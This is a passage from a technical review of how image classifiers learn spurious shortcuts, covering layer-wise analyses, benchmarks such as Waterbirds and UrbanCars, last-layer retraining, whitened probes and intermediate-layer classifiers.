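| Measure | Dataset | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | CIFAR-10 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
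| | CelebA | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| Forgetting | CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| | Waterbirds | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
| | CelebA | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

Networks encode the shortcut gradually, at a depth that depends on what it looks like. They encode the corner digit in early layers and sex in later ones. The depth also depends on the architecture, and the transformer encoded 80% of the digit's effect in blocks 1 and 2, whereas ConvNeXt-T encoded 68% of it in block 3.

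Forgetting is much more uniform across the four architectures and three datasets. Blocks 0 to 3 together account for only 2% to 9% of the gap, block 4 for 11% to 30%, and the classifier for 67% to 88%. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that deeper layers are mainly responsible for forgetting core features. But the classifier, the largest contributor, produces no representation. Its share is the extra error that disappears when only the classifier learns from clean data, so the core feature could still be read from the classifier's input, and the classifier gave it too little weight.

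For the ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the percentages translate into approximate error rates:

| Blocks shaped by skewed data | Blocks trained on clean data | Error on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| none | all | 2.1% |
| 0 to 3 | block 4 and classifier | about 3% |
| 0 to 4 | classifier | about 7.5% |
| all | none | 18.2% |

A better classifier on the same penultimate representation removes two thirds of the damage, which favours Kirichenko and colleagues. Most of the remaining 5.4 points come from block 4. Block 3 evidently still supplied information that block 4, after training on skewed data, no longer passed on in a linearly readable form. This favours Uselis and Oh, although it doesn't show that a linear probe on block 3 would reach 3%, because the hybrid retrains all of block 4 on clean data, and several layers can make features usable in ways that a linear probe cannot.

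Pretraining seems to protect the lower layers from forgetting. In a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on Waterbirds, the skew raised the error from 7.1% to 36.7%, and blocks 0 to 3 accounted for 23% of the forgetting, compared with 5% in the pretrained network. For VGG-11 the figures were 22% and 3%. Tsoy and Konstantinov write that forgetting is generally even more concentrated in the top layers when networks train from scratch, but their Waterbirds results show the opposite. If the Waterbirds pattern holds generally, the earlier layers of a network trained from scratch would be a less dependable source of core features than those of a pretrained one.

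For the pretrained transformer on CIFAR-10, most of the extra damage from a stronger shortcut was in the classifier. When the proportion of skewed images rose from 15 of 16 to 127 of 128, the total gap grew from 5.2 to 14.1 points and the classifier's share of forgetting rose from 64% to 81%, so the part due to the representation grew only from about 1.9 to 2.7 points.

Percentages like these depend on which blocks change together. When Tsoy and Konstantinov replaced one block at a time, no block accounted for the whole gap, and the individual contributions usually did not add up to 100%. In a VGG-11 trained on skewed CelebA, using a clean block 4 while every other block learned from skewed data even raised the error, from 21.3% to 32.5%. They suggest that the clean block carried the shortcut poorly, so the blocks around it mixed core and spurious features to pass the shortcut through.

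Dataset and architecture explained more than 80% of the variation in where pretrained networks encoded the shortcut. Skew frequency and optimiser explained about 60% of the variation in where they forgot the core feature. The measurements also helped predict which blocks would benefit from freezing or a different learning rate, but not which would benefit from a different weight penalty. Tsoy and Konstantinov infer that layer-specific remedies need tuning for each dataset and architecture. The same probably applies to choosing a layer to probe.

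### Two shortcuts in the same picture

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, so a method can do well on it by handling that one alone. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, which has two. Each picture shows a car in the centre, and the shortcuts are the background and another object to the car's right. The task is to tell urban cars (such as sedans and hatchbacks) from country cars (such as trucks and vans). Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country ones include forest roads. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and country ones include cows and horses.

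In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in $0.95 \times 0.95 = 90.25\%$ of pictures, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* gives 4,000 training images per class, so neither matches in only 20 pictures across the two classes. In the validation and test sets, the background and the object are not correlated with the car.

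Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects those rare cases, so Li and colleagues added three measures of how far accuracy drops from its level under training proportions when only the background is uncommon, when only the object is, and when both are. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 with ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy under training proportions. Its accuracy dropped by 8.3 points with an uncommon background, 10.1 with an uncommon object and 61.4 with both. Either shortcut can largely make up for the other's absence, so testing one at a time makes a network look far more robust than it is.

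Li and colleagues found that methods designed to remove shortcuts often reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on the other. Sebra, a method that uses no shortcut labels, may be an example. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, it cut the background drop from 8.3 to 3.8 points, but its drop for uncommon objects was 14.8 points instead of 10.1. The 14.8 figure had a standard deviation of 8.0 over three runs, so this example is weak evidence on its own.

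Li and colleagues also found a natural shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of the class "carton" carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation pictures of cartons do. To test whether models rely on the watermark, they made ImageNet-W by laying a transparent watermark over every validation picture. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, also gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, and Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in a large dataset of the kind used to train such models.

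Training on pictures with altered textures, which is meant to make models rely less on texture, had mixed effects on reliance on the watermark. The drop in overall accuracy shrank from 26.7 to 17.3 points, but the gain in carton accuracy grew from 40 to 52 points. With 50 validation pictures per class, that increase is six carton pictures.

The same risk applies to probing a lower layer. The probe might rely less on the background but more on some other cue, and testing on Waterbirds would detect only the first change. Any claim that a lower layer is generally more robust therefore needs a test with several shortcuts.

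### Removing a cue partway through the network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, followed UrbanCars and Waterbirds shortcuts through networks that had already finished training. They ran the network on a picture and on a copy without the shortcut, for example the same car without the cow. At a chosen layer they took the activations at the positions where the cow had been and replaced them with those from the copy, then let the rest of the network run. If $z$ is the score of the class originally predicted, the withdrawability at layer $l$ is

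$$W_l = \frac{z(\text{original}) - z(\text{replaced at } l)}{z(\text{original}) - z(\text{cue removed from the picture})}$$

If the score is 5 with the cow, 2 without it and 2.3 after the replacement, then $W_l = 2.7/3 = 0.9$, so the replacement undoes 90% of the cow's effect. A second measure, locality, is the fraction of the total difference between the two runs' activations that lies within the cue's original area. Wang and Lu say a cue has locked in at the first of several consecutive layers where withdrawability is below a threshold.

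| Network | Dataset | Locality fell first | Cue locked in | Median depth of lock-in | Worst-group gain from acting before lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | UrbanCars | 79.6% | 86.2% | 66% | 6.1 points |
| ViT-B/16 | UrbanCars | 82.9% | 89.4% | 62% | 7.0 points |
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 84.7% | 90.8% | 61% | 7.4 points |
| ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds | 88.5% | 93.1% | 57% | 8.6 points |

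The last column compares the best replacement layer before lock-in with the best one after it. On UrbanCars, the effect of a background or an object usually spreads beyond its own area first, and about two thirds of the way up the network, editing that area can no longer remove it. The depth varies considerably between pictures. For ResNet-50 on UrbanCars, the middle half of cases lock in between 57% and 75% of the way up.

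Wang and Lu never replace a vision transformer's class token, the one vector its classifier reads, because the token has no position in the image. Once attention has copied the cue into the class token, editing the patch vectors can't remove the cue, and after the last block withdrawability must be zero. Lock-in is therefore expected in a transformer, and the informative result is how early it happens.

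Wang and Lu also trained a small module that picks a layer for each picture and replaces the activations in the cue's area with an estimate of what they would be without the cue. Averaged over the two networks, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 47.7% to 77.3%. Using one fixed layer for all pictures gave 73.9%. The module needs a mask that marks the cue in each test picture, which real applications rarely have. Baselines vary widely on this dataset, and *Peel, Don't Whack* reports 20.0% for a single ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

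These experiments measure the shortcut but not the core feature. They support intervening at a lower layer when one knows where the shortcut is, but a linear probe at that layer is trained without that information.

### Features that stay stable when the image is corrupted

Noise, blur and fog involve no planted shortcut, but they allow a similar comparison between layers, because the experimenter has both the clean and the damaged version of every picture. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, compare how much a feature changes with how much the picture changes. Let $x$ be a picture, $h(x)$ its corrupted version, and $z$ and $\hat z$ the values of one feature on the two. The feature is $\gamma$-robust if

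$$\frac{\lVert z - \hat z \rVert}{\lVert x - h(x) \rVert} < \gamma$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, for instance, a feature qualifies if it changes less than half as much as the image, with both changes measured by a normalised norm. In a pretrained ResNet-18, the proportion of qualifying features fell steadily from the first layer to the fifth and the ninth, in the paper's numbering. The decline appeared under both noise and fog, was sharpest at strict thresholds, and held for the other corruptions tested.

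This agrees with Uselis and Oh's hypothesis that intermediate features change less than penultimate ones when the input changes, but the criterion ignores whether a feature is useful. A feature with the same value for every picture is perfectly stable but carries no information about the label. A layer with larger values will look less stable unless the normalisation also removes differences in scale between layers.

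In a separate test of usefulness, Yang and colleagues ranked the first-layer filters by stability, kept one half, set the other half to zero, and fitted linear classifiers to clean images at several depths. Across 15 types of corruption, accuracy dropped less from clean to corrupted images when they kept the stable half. The drop is an imperfect measure, because a classifier that does worse on clean images has less accuracy to lose. The test also changes only the first layer, so it links stable early features to robustness higher up but does not establish that instability in the upper layers makes predictions fail.

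## Last-layer retraining as evidence that the last layer keeps enough

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments with planted shortcuts, training only the final classifier on clean data removed most of the damage. The best argument against using lower layers starts from this result. If the fault is in the classifier's few thousand weights, a few hundred suitable images can correct them, and there is no need to search for a better layer.

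The main results behind this case date from 2022 and 2023. Two papers from 2025 and 2026 re-examine them but mostly use the same benchmarks and the same ResNet-50, so there is little evidence here about the much larger vision models of recent years.

### Deep Feature Reweighting, step by step

Kirichenko and colleagues call their procedure Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the whole network on the ordinary training set, minimising average error. This step needs no group labels.
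2. Discard the final classifier and freeze every layer below it.
3. Take a validation set that the network has not trained on and label the group of each image. Keep every image of the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to the penultimate representations of these images by logistic regression.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

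On Waterbirds, a draw has fewer images than the classifier has weights, so the regression includes an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. The strength of this penalty is the only setting that needs tuning in DFR.

The table compares DFR with group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method, which gives more weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest loss. Two of the datasets are text. The MultiNLI task is to say whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and negation words are the spurious feature. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are the spurious feature.

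| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR comes within three points of group DRO on every dataset, although it needs group labels only for the validation set, while group DRO needs one for every training image. The comparison slightly favours DFR because it fits weights to the validation images, which group DRO uses only to choose settings. Average accuracy falls because it weights the groups by their training proportions, and the shortcut is useful at those proportions.

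These results are strong evidence that a linear classifier can read bird type and hair colour from the penultimate layer. But because DFR uses only that layer, they don't show how it compares with others. On Waterbirds, DFR still misclassifies about one in fourteen images in the worst group, and we can't tell from these results whether a classifier on a lower layer would get those images right.

### When the core feature doesn't arrive

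Kirichenko and colleagues also removed both minority groups from Waterbirds, so that the background predicted every training label, and trained a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the usual test images but 94% when the same birds appeared against plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. The first network could therefore recognise the birds nearly as well, but it relied on the background when one was present.

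They then repeated the test without pretraining, on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. The shortcut is a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. The bottom half determines the label and comes from one of three pairs: 7 or 9, coat or dress, or car or truck. When the two halves always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was 0% for all three pairs. Refitting the classifier on balanced images raised it to a high level for digits and clothes, but not for cars and trucks.

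A control experiment shows that the result for clothes is weaker evidence than it seems. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on only the top halves of the pictures, so it never saw a coat or a dress, and then refitted its classifier on the full pictures. This control reached 92.1% on clothes, 92.5% on the digits 7 and 9, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. When the shortcut was perfect, the network trained on full pictures did clearly better than the control only on the digits, where it reached 99%. It did about as well as the control on clothes and vehicles, so nothing suggests that it learned the core feature from the training labels in those two cases.

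When the shortcut agreed with the label 99% or 95% of the time, the refitted classifiers came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three pairs and beat the control. A small share of counterexamples was enough for the core feature to reach the last layer. Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with bit strings show that this isn't always the case, though the hard feature in their data sometimes disagreed with the label.

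### Backgrounds and textures on ImageNet

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, so Kirichenko and colleagues looked for shortcuts that networks had learned from ordinary photographs. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new classifier to the original images of ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The network scored 92% on objects cut out and placed on black, but 86% on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Refitting the classifier with random-background images improved accuracy on both tests and on objects placed in front of paintings. When half of the refitting images were originals, accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly fell.

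The second shortcut is texture. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when a picture combines the shape of one class with the texture of another. Stylised ImageNet removes the original textures by redrawing each photograph in the style of a painting, which makes shape more useful for classification. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur to images.

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
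|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| only the classifier refitted, stylised images | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| only the classifier refitted, both kinds | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| whole network trained, stylised images | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| whole network trained, both kinds | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

With both kinds of images, refitting the classifier improved results on ImageNet-R by 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 for training the whole network. On ImageNet-C, the gains were 0.9 and 5.9 points. The penultimate layer therefore seems to keep most of the features needed to handle a change of style, but far fewer of those needed for noise and blur. Refitting also falls far short of the 81.4% shape bias that a network can reach by training on stylised images alone. These gaps don't show that the ordinary network had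 the missing features in its lower layers, since training the whole network on new images changes every layer and can create features that no layer had before.

### Specialised training, and what pretraining contributes

If robust training methods worked by building better features, a network trained with group DRO should still beat an ordinarily trained one after both get a new final classifier. Izmailov and colleagues ran this comparison on four image and two text datasets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% after ordinary training and 90.6% after group DRO. After DFR refitted the final classifiers, it was 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively. Across all the datasets, no specialised method kept an advantage of more than one or two points over ordinary training once both had a refitted classifier. DFR did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on a satellite dataset whose test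 images were newer than its training images. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO mainly learns better weights in the final layer.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary training destroys core features that a better objective would preserve. But every network in the comparison started from pretrained weights and made its predictions from the penultimate layer. If all the training methods lost the same feature before that layer, their scores after last-layer retraining would still agree.

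Pretraining accounts for most of the Waterbirds result. Izmailov and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet and fitted a classifier to the balanced Waterbirds validation images. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, and training the features on Waterbirds as well raised this to 92.9%. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger dataset where many of the Waterbirds species have their own classes, reached 94% without that feature training and 94.3% with it. Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning.

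So the Waterbirds experiments largely show that a pretrained network keeps its bird features when it trains on data with a shortcut. They are much weaker evidence that training on such data would produce good bird features from scratch. When Izmailov and colleagues started a ResNet-50 from random weights, the refitted classifier wasn't competitive on Waterbirds or on satellite images. On CelebA, the gap between random and pretrained weights was much smaller, and features improved with training for every model they tried. CelebA is therefore better evidence that ordinary training builds core features despite a shortcut.

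They also compared 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, covering many architectures. Worst-group accuracy after refitting rose almost linearly with accuracy on ordinary data, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. On chest X-rays, where the shortcut is a drain that doctors insert to treat the disease, this relationship did not hold and refitting often did not help.

### Balance in the held-out images

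DFR both fits the classifier to images the network hasn't memorised and balances the groups. An earlier study had reported gains even from held-out images with the same group imbalance as the training set, so Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) separated the two changes in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

Their first hypothesis was neural collapse. A classifier fitted to collapsed training images would learn mostly from the majority group, while held-out images, which haven't collapsed, would give a new classifier more to learn from. They measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, which would be zero at full collapse. On all four datasets it fell in the first few epochs and then levelled off, even with more than three times the usual training steps. However, the ResNet-50 vectors they measured have 100,352 numbers, which is 7 × 7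 × 2,048, so they appear to have used the feature grid before averaging. Two images with the bird in different places would differ on that grid even if the averaged vectors that the classifier uses were nearly the same. The result makes collapse a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it.

They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the network's training set and for the held-out set. Refitting the last layer clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. Worst-group accuracy after refitting at a given ratio was also close to that of a whole network trained at the same ratio, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. This strengthens the case that the last layer keeps enough, because training the whole network on balanced data could have improved every layer, yet it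 did little better than refitting the last layer alone.

These experiments also come close to the test for memorisation proposed earlier, which was to fit the classifier to fresh images with the usual imbalance. Hill and colleagues found no gain from such images on any of the four datasets when they did not rebalance the classes. This is only weak evidence against memorisation on Waterbirds, because their held-out set was a fifth of the training data and so contained only about 11 waterbirds on land. The evidence is stronger on CelebA, where they used half of the validation set.

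### Neurons that respond to both features

A classifier can score higher on its worst group and still use the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to classifying photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign training images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and no malignant one does. They created the missing group for validation and testing by pasting patches into malignant images.

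| Group | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Refitting raised accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8% on what Le and colleagues call the worst group, the one on which the ordinary network did worst. But after refitting, the network did worst on benign images without a patch, so the lowest group accuracy rose only to 77.7%.

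The new classifier also seems to still react to patches, since it scores 13 points higher on malignant images with a patch than on those without. That is surprising, because every training image with a patch was benign. Perhaps pasted patches look different from real ones, and the classifier learned from the 60 pasted examples in the validation set to treat them as a sign of malignancy. Le and colleagues don't test this explanation, which would mean that the refitting data introduced a new shortcut.

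Their own argument rests on individual neurons, each of which is one of the 2,048 numbers that the classifier takes as input. Each neuron's value is an average over positions in the image, so one can map which part of the image produced it. DFR set 96% of the weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the neurons it dropped responded to patches or image borders and hardly to the lesion. Some of the neurons with large weights responded only to the lesion, but others responded to the lesion when it was alone and switched to the patch when there was one.

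Mixed neurons limit what retraining the last layer can do. If a neuron adds a patch signal to a lesion signal, a linear classifier can subtract the patch signal using another neuron that carries only that signal. If the patch signal replaces the lesion signal, the classifier can't recover the lesion signal from that neuron and has to rely on others. The loss would then have happened below the classifier, and a lower layer might still keep the two signals separate, but Le and colleagues didn't test this. They also caution that activation maps may be inaccurate and that the skin results may not carry over to other datasets. Their evidence for mixed neurons consists of selected examples, with no count of how common such neurons are.

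They leave open whether the remaining reliance on patches comes from the representation or from how logistic regression chooses the weights. A later result shows that the method of choosing weights matters a great deal.

### Whitening: features that are present but expensive to use

A linear probe rarely has a unique solution, especially when it has more weights than there are images, and a penalty on the size of the weights determines which one it reaches. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual penalty favours the features that vary most.

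Let $x$ be a representation with its mean subtracted, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the representation varies and how the numbers vary together. It factors as $\Sigma = U \Lambda U^\top$. The columns of $U$ are directions that are uncorrelated with each other, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ on the diagonal of $\Lambda$ are the variances along them. Whitening rescales every direction to variance 1:

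$$z = \Lambda^{-1/2} U^\top x$$

Written in these coordinates, logistic regression with the usual squared penalty on the original weights minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i v^\top z_i}\right) + \tau \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $v_k$ is the influence of direction $k$ on the score and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the background varies with a standard deviation of 5 and the bird with a standard deviation of 1, so that their eigenvalues are 25 and 1. Giving the background the same influence as the bird then costs 25 times less. If one fits the probe to $z$ directly, the penalty becomes $\tau \sum_k v_k^2$ and both directions cost the same.

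The same preference appears without a penalty when the classes are linearly separable, because gradient descent then approaches the max-margin classifier, which separates the training images with the smallest weights. This may matter less in practice, since Hill and colleagues found that refitted classifiers were still far from that limit after ten times the usual number of steps. The argument from the penalty doesn't depend on reaching that limit.

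Holstege and colleagues illustrate the effect with 1,000 artificial examples. The core feature is almost noiseless, the spurious one is five times larger but agrees with the label only 90% of the time, and the other coordinates are noise. With enough noise coordinates, an ordinary probe classifies the 90% using the spurious feature and fits the other 10% using chance patterns in the noise. So a probe can memorise minority examples even if the network beneath it hasn't. With whitening, worst-group accuracy is nearly perfect as long as there are fewer noise coordinates than examples. For the case with more, they prove which weights the whitened max-margin classifier approaches, and with these settings the formulas give weights of about 0.97 for the core feature and 0.004 for the spurious one.

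They then fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds and CelebA and fitted probes to the penultimate layer using the ordinary, imbalanced training images. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points, averaged over ten networks. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI, where they used BERT. Standardising each feature separately, a common practice, leaves the features correlated. On Waterbirds it did 23.6 points worse than whitening, or about 10 points worse than no preprocessing.

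Adding whitening to DFR helped on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets. The Waterbirds gain may be partly due to a change in the setup. The validation set in this experiment keeps the 95% correlation and has only 13 waterbirds on land, so a balanced sample contains 52 images instead of the 532 in the original DFR. The penalty matters more when there is less data.

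Whitening helps only if the shortcut varies more than the core feature and the core feature predicts the label well. It would change nothing in the earlier colour and shape example, where both features had the same scale and colour was the better predictor. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that high-variance features aren't always spurious, and suggest that predicting MultiNLI labels may require the negation words.

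Whitening is reversible if no direction has zero variance, so it adds no information and gives the probe no new decision boundary. The 13.5 points on Waterbirds therefore come from core features that were already linearly readable at the penultimate layer, in low-variance directions that the penalty discouraged the probe from using. This complicates any comparison between layers, because a probe on a lower layer with more evenly spread variance could be more robust than one on the penultimate layer even if both layers held the same features in linearly readable form. Whitening every layer before fitting the probes would remove this advantage, but Holstege and colleagues whitened only the last one.

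## Classifiers trained on intermediate layers and tested under shift

The last-layer experiments refitted classifiers only on the penultimate layer. Uselis and Oh (ICLR 2025) compared that layer with earlier ones. They froze trained networks, most of them public, fitted a linear classifier to each layer in turn, and tested each classifier on shifted data.

### One classifier per layer

If $r_l(x)$ is the representation of picture $x$ at layer $l$, the intermediate layer classifier (ILC) at that layer computes

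$$\mathrm{ILC}_l(x) = W_l\, r_l(x) + b_l$$

The matrix $W_l$ has one row per class and one column per number in the representation. An ILC is mathematically the same as the linear probe of Alain and Bengio, but they used probes to examine a network, whereas an ILC replaces the network's own classifier. The layers above $l$ can then be skipped at test time, which saves some computation. Last-layer retraining is the special case where $l$ is the penultimate layer. Uselis and Oh leave that layer out of the candidates, so "best layer" in their results always means a layer below it.

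For each layer, they tried three learning rates and three or four strengths of an $\ell_1$ penalty. Each probe received every activation in its layer, without averaging over the image.

They count eight layers in a ResNet, and it matters what these are. Going by their list of components, the first three are the initial convolution, a rescaling step and a pooling step. The next four are the stages, and the eighth is the averaging over positions that produces the penultimate representation. The sizes they report for a small ResNet-18 (8,192, 4,096, 2,048 and 512 numbers at layers 5 to 8) fit this reading. For a ResNet-50 and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it gives:

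| Layer | Output | Numbers per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | stage 1 | 802,816 |
| 5 | stage 2 | 401,408 |
| 6 | stage 3 | 200,704 |
| 7 | stage 4, positions kept separate | 100,352 |
| 8 (penultimate) | stage 4, averaged over positions | 2,048 |

If layer 7 does better than layer 8, the cause is the averaging step and not anything the network learned to discard, because no trained weights lie between the two layers. The best-performing layers in the paper are mostly 5, 6 and 7. Layer 5 is earlier in a ResNet-50 than its number suggests, since it comes after only 7 of the 16 residual blocks.

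### Few-shot and zero-shot

Uselis and Oh use four sets of data, and two of them are always shifted:

| Purpose | Few-shot | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| training the network | original data | original data |
| training the probe | shifted data | the network's own training data |
| choosing the layer and the probe's settings | shifted data | shifted data |
| final test | shifted data | shifted data |

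"Few-shot" can mean several hundred labelled pictures. For Waterbirds it means the same kind of balanced sample as in DFR.

The paper's text counts nine datasets, although its own table lists ten:

| Kind of shift | Datasets |
|---|---|
| a feature's relation to the label changes | coloured MNIST |
| group proportions change | Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiCelebA |
| corruption of the picture | CIFAR-10C, CIFAR-100C |
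| change of image style | ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, cue-conflict, silhouette |

MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with several shortcuts at once. CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C contain corrupted CIFAR images from 10 and 100 classes, respectively. Uselis and Oh used only the strongest level of each corruption and treated each of the 19 types as a separate dataset. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they used five ResNet-50 networks per dataset that Kirichenko and colleagues had published.

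### Probes trained on shifted data

When the probe trains on all the available shifted data, its accuracy measures what a linear classifier can extract from a layer. The table shows how many points more accurate the probe was on the best intermediate layer than on the penultimate one.

| Dataset | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| coloured MNIST | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10C | +6.3 | +1.3 |
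| CIFAR-100C | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| MultiCelebA | +6.3 | |
| CelebA | +1.1 | |
| Waterbirds | +0.1 | |

On Waterbirds, layer 7 reached 94.0% accuracy on the worst group and the penultimate layer 93.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues are therefore right about the two datasets they mainly relied on, since given balanced data, the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 does as well as any other on Waterbirds and nearly as well on CelebA. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that retraining the last stage on clean data recovered more Waterbirds accuracy than retraining the classifier alone. Their data was more heavily skewed, but it seems from these results that a linear classifier on a lower layer can't recover as much accuracy as a retrained stage can.

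Coloured MNIST is the clearest case of the opposite result. The probe on the penultimate layer was trained on data where colour no longer helped predict the label, which favoured using the digit, but it scored 16.8 points lower than a probe on a lower layer. Processing between the two layers made the digit harder for a probe to decode.

Two controls in the appendix test whether such gains are real. One is the non-linear probe, which, as noted earlier, did not make up for the penultimate layer's weaker performance in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10C. On CIFAR-100C, it made little difference at the ResNet's top three layers. In a vision transformer on CIFAR-10C, it helped the lower layers more than the penultimate one, widening the gap between the best layer and the penultimate one from 1.3 to 2.6 points.

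The other control deals with size. A lower layer gives the probe many more numbers, and so more ways to fit the data. Uselis and Oh reduced every layer of a ResNet-18 to 512 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the representations vary most:

| Layer | Original size | Accuracy, original size | Accuracy, 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,192 | 74.3% | 71.4% |
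| 6 | 4,096 | 75.3% | 74.6% |
| 7 | 2,048 | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| 8 | 512 | 69.9% | 69.9% |

Layer 6 keeps nearly all of its advantage, so size doesn't explain that advantage on CIFAR-10C. Layers 7 and 8 are nearly equal, as one would expect if only averaging separates them. However, Uselis and Oh ran this control only on CIFAR-10C, and the layers differ far more in size in the ResNet-50 networks for Waterbirds and CelebA.

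### When shifted labels are scarce

The advantage of lower layers grew when the probes had fewer shifted images to learn from. With 3% of those images or less, probes on intermediate layers beat probes on the penultimate layer by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. With a quarter of the data, the gains were 12 points on coloured MNIST, 3.6 on CIFAR-10C and 1.0 on CIFAR-100C. The pattern was the same but weaker in vision transformers.

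The experiment didn't simulate having only a handful of labels, because Uselis and Oh used all the shifted data that the probe didn't train on to choose the layer and the settings. On Waterbirds, 3% of the 532 balanced pictures is about 16, which leaves some 516 labelled pictures for the choice. Last-layer retraining had the same pictures for tuning, but it could choose only among 12 settings for one layer, while the ILC could choose among 12 settings for each of seven. Probes fitted to 16 pictures probably differ a lot in quality, and picking the best of 84 with 516 labelled pictures is itself a way of learning from those pictures. Someone who had only 16 labels would have to split them between training and tuning, and these results don't show which layer would then do best.

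On MultiCelebA, probes trained on 20% of the data reached 79.0% worst-group accuracy at the best intermediate layer and 73.9% at the penultimate layer. With all the data, accuracy rose to 76.4% at the penultimate layer but only to 79.6% at the intermediate one. Much of the lower layer's advantage here is therefore that it needs fewer labels.

### Probes trained only on original data

The paper's zero-shot results are more surprising. For these, each probe trains on the same pictures as the network, with the same spurious correlation and no group labels. The table compares the probes' worst-group accuracy with that of three other methods.

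| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiCelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | |
| penultimate layer, probe trained on original data | 79.4% | 56.0% | 20.8% |
| best intermediate layer, probe trained on original data | 87.1% | 82.0% | 46.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5% | 88.8% | |
| DFR, classifier fitted to balanced shifted data | 92.9% | 88.6% | 76.4% |

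Just Train Twice trains a second network with more weight on the images the first one misclassified. Correct-N-Contrast trains a new network to give similar representations to images of the same class that differ in the shortcut. An intermediate-layer classifier (ILC) roughly matches Just Train Twice without training any network, but it scores well below Correct-N-Contrast on CelebA.

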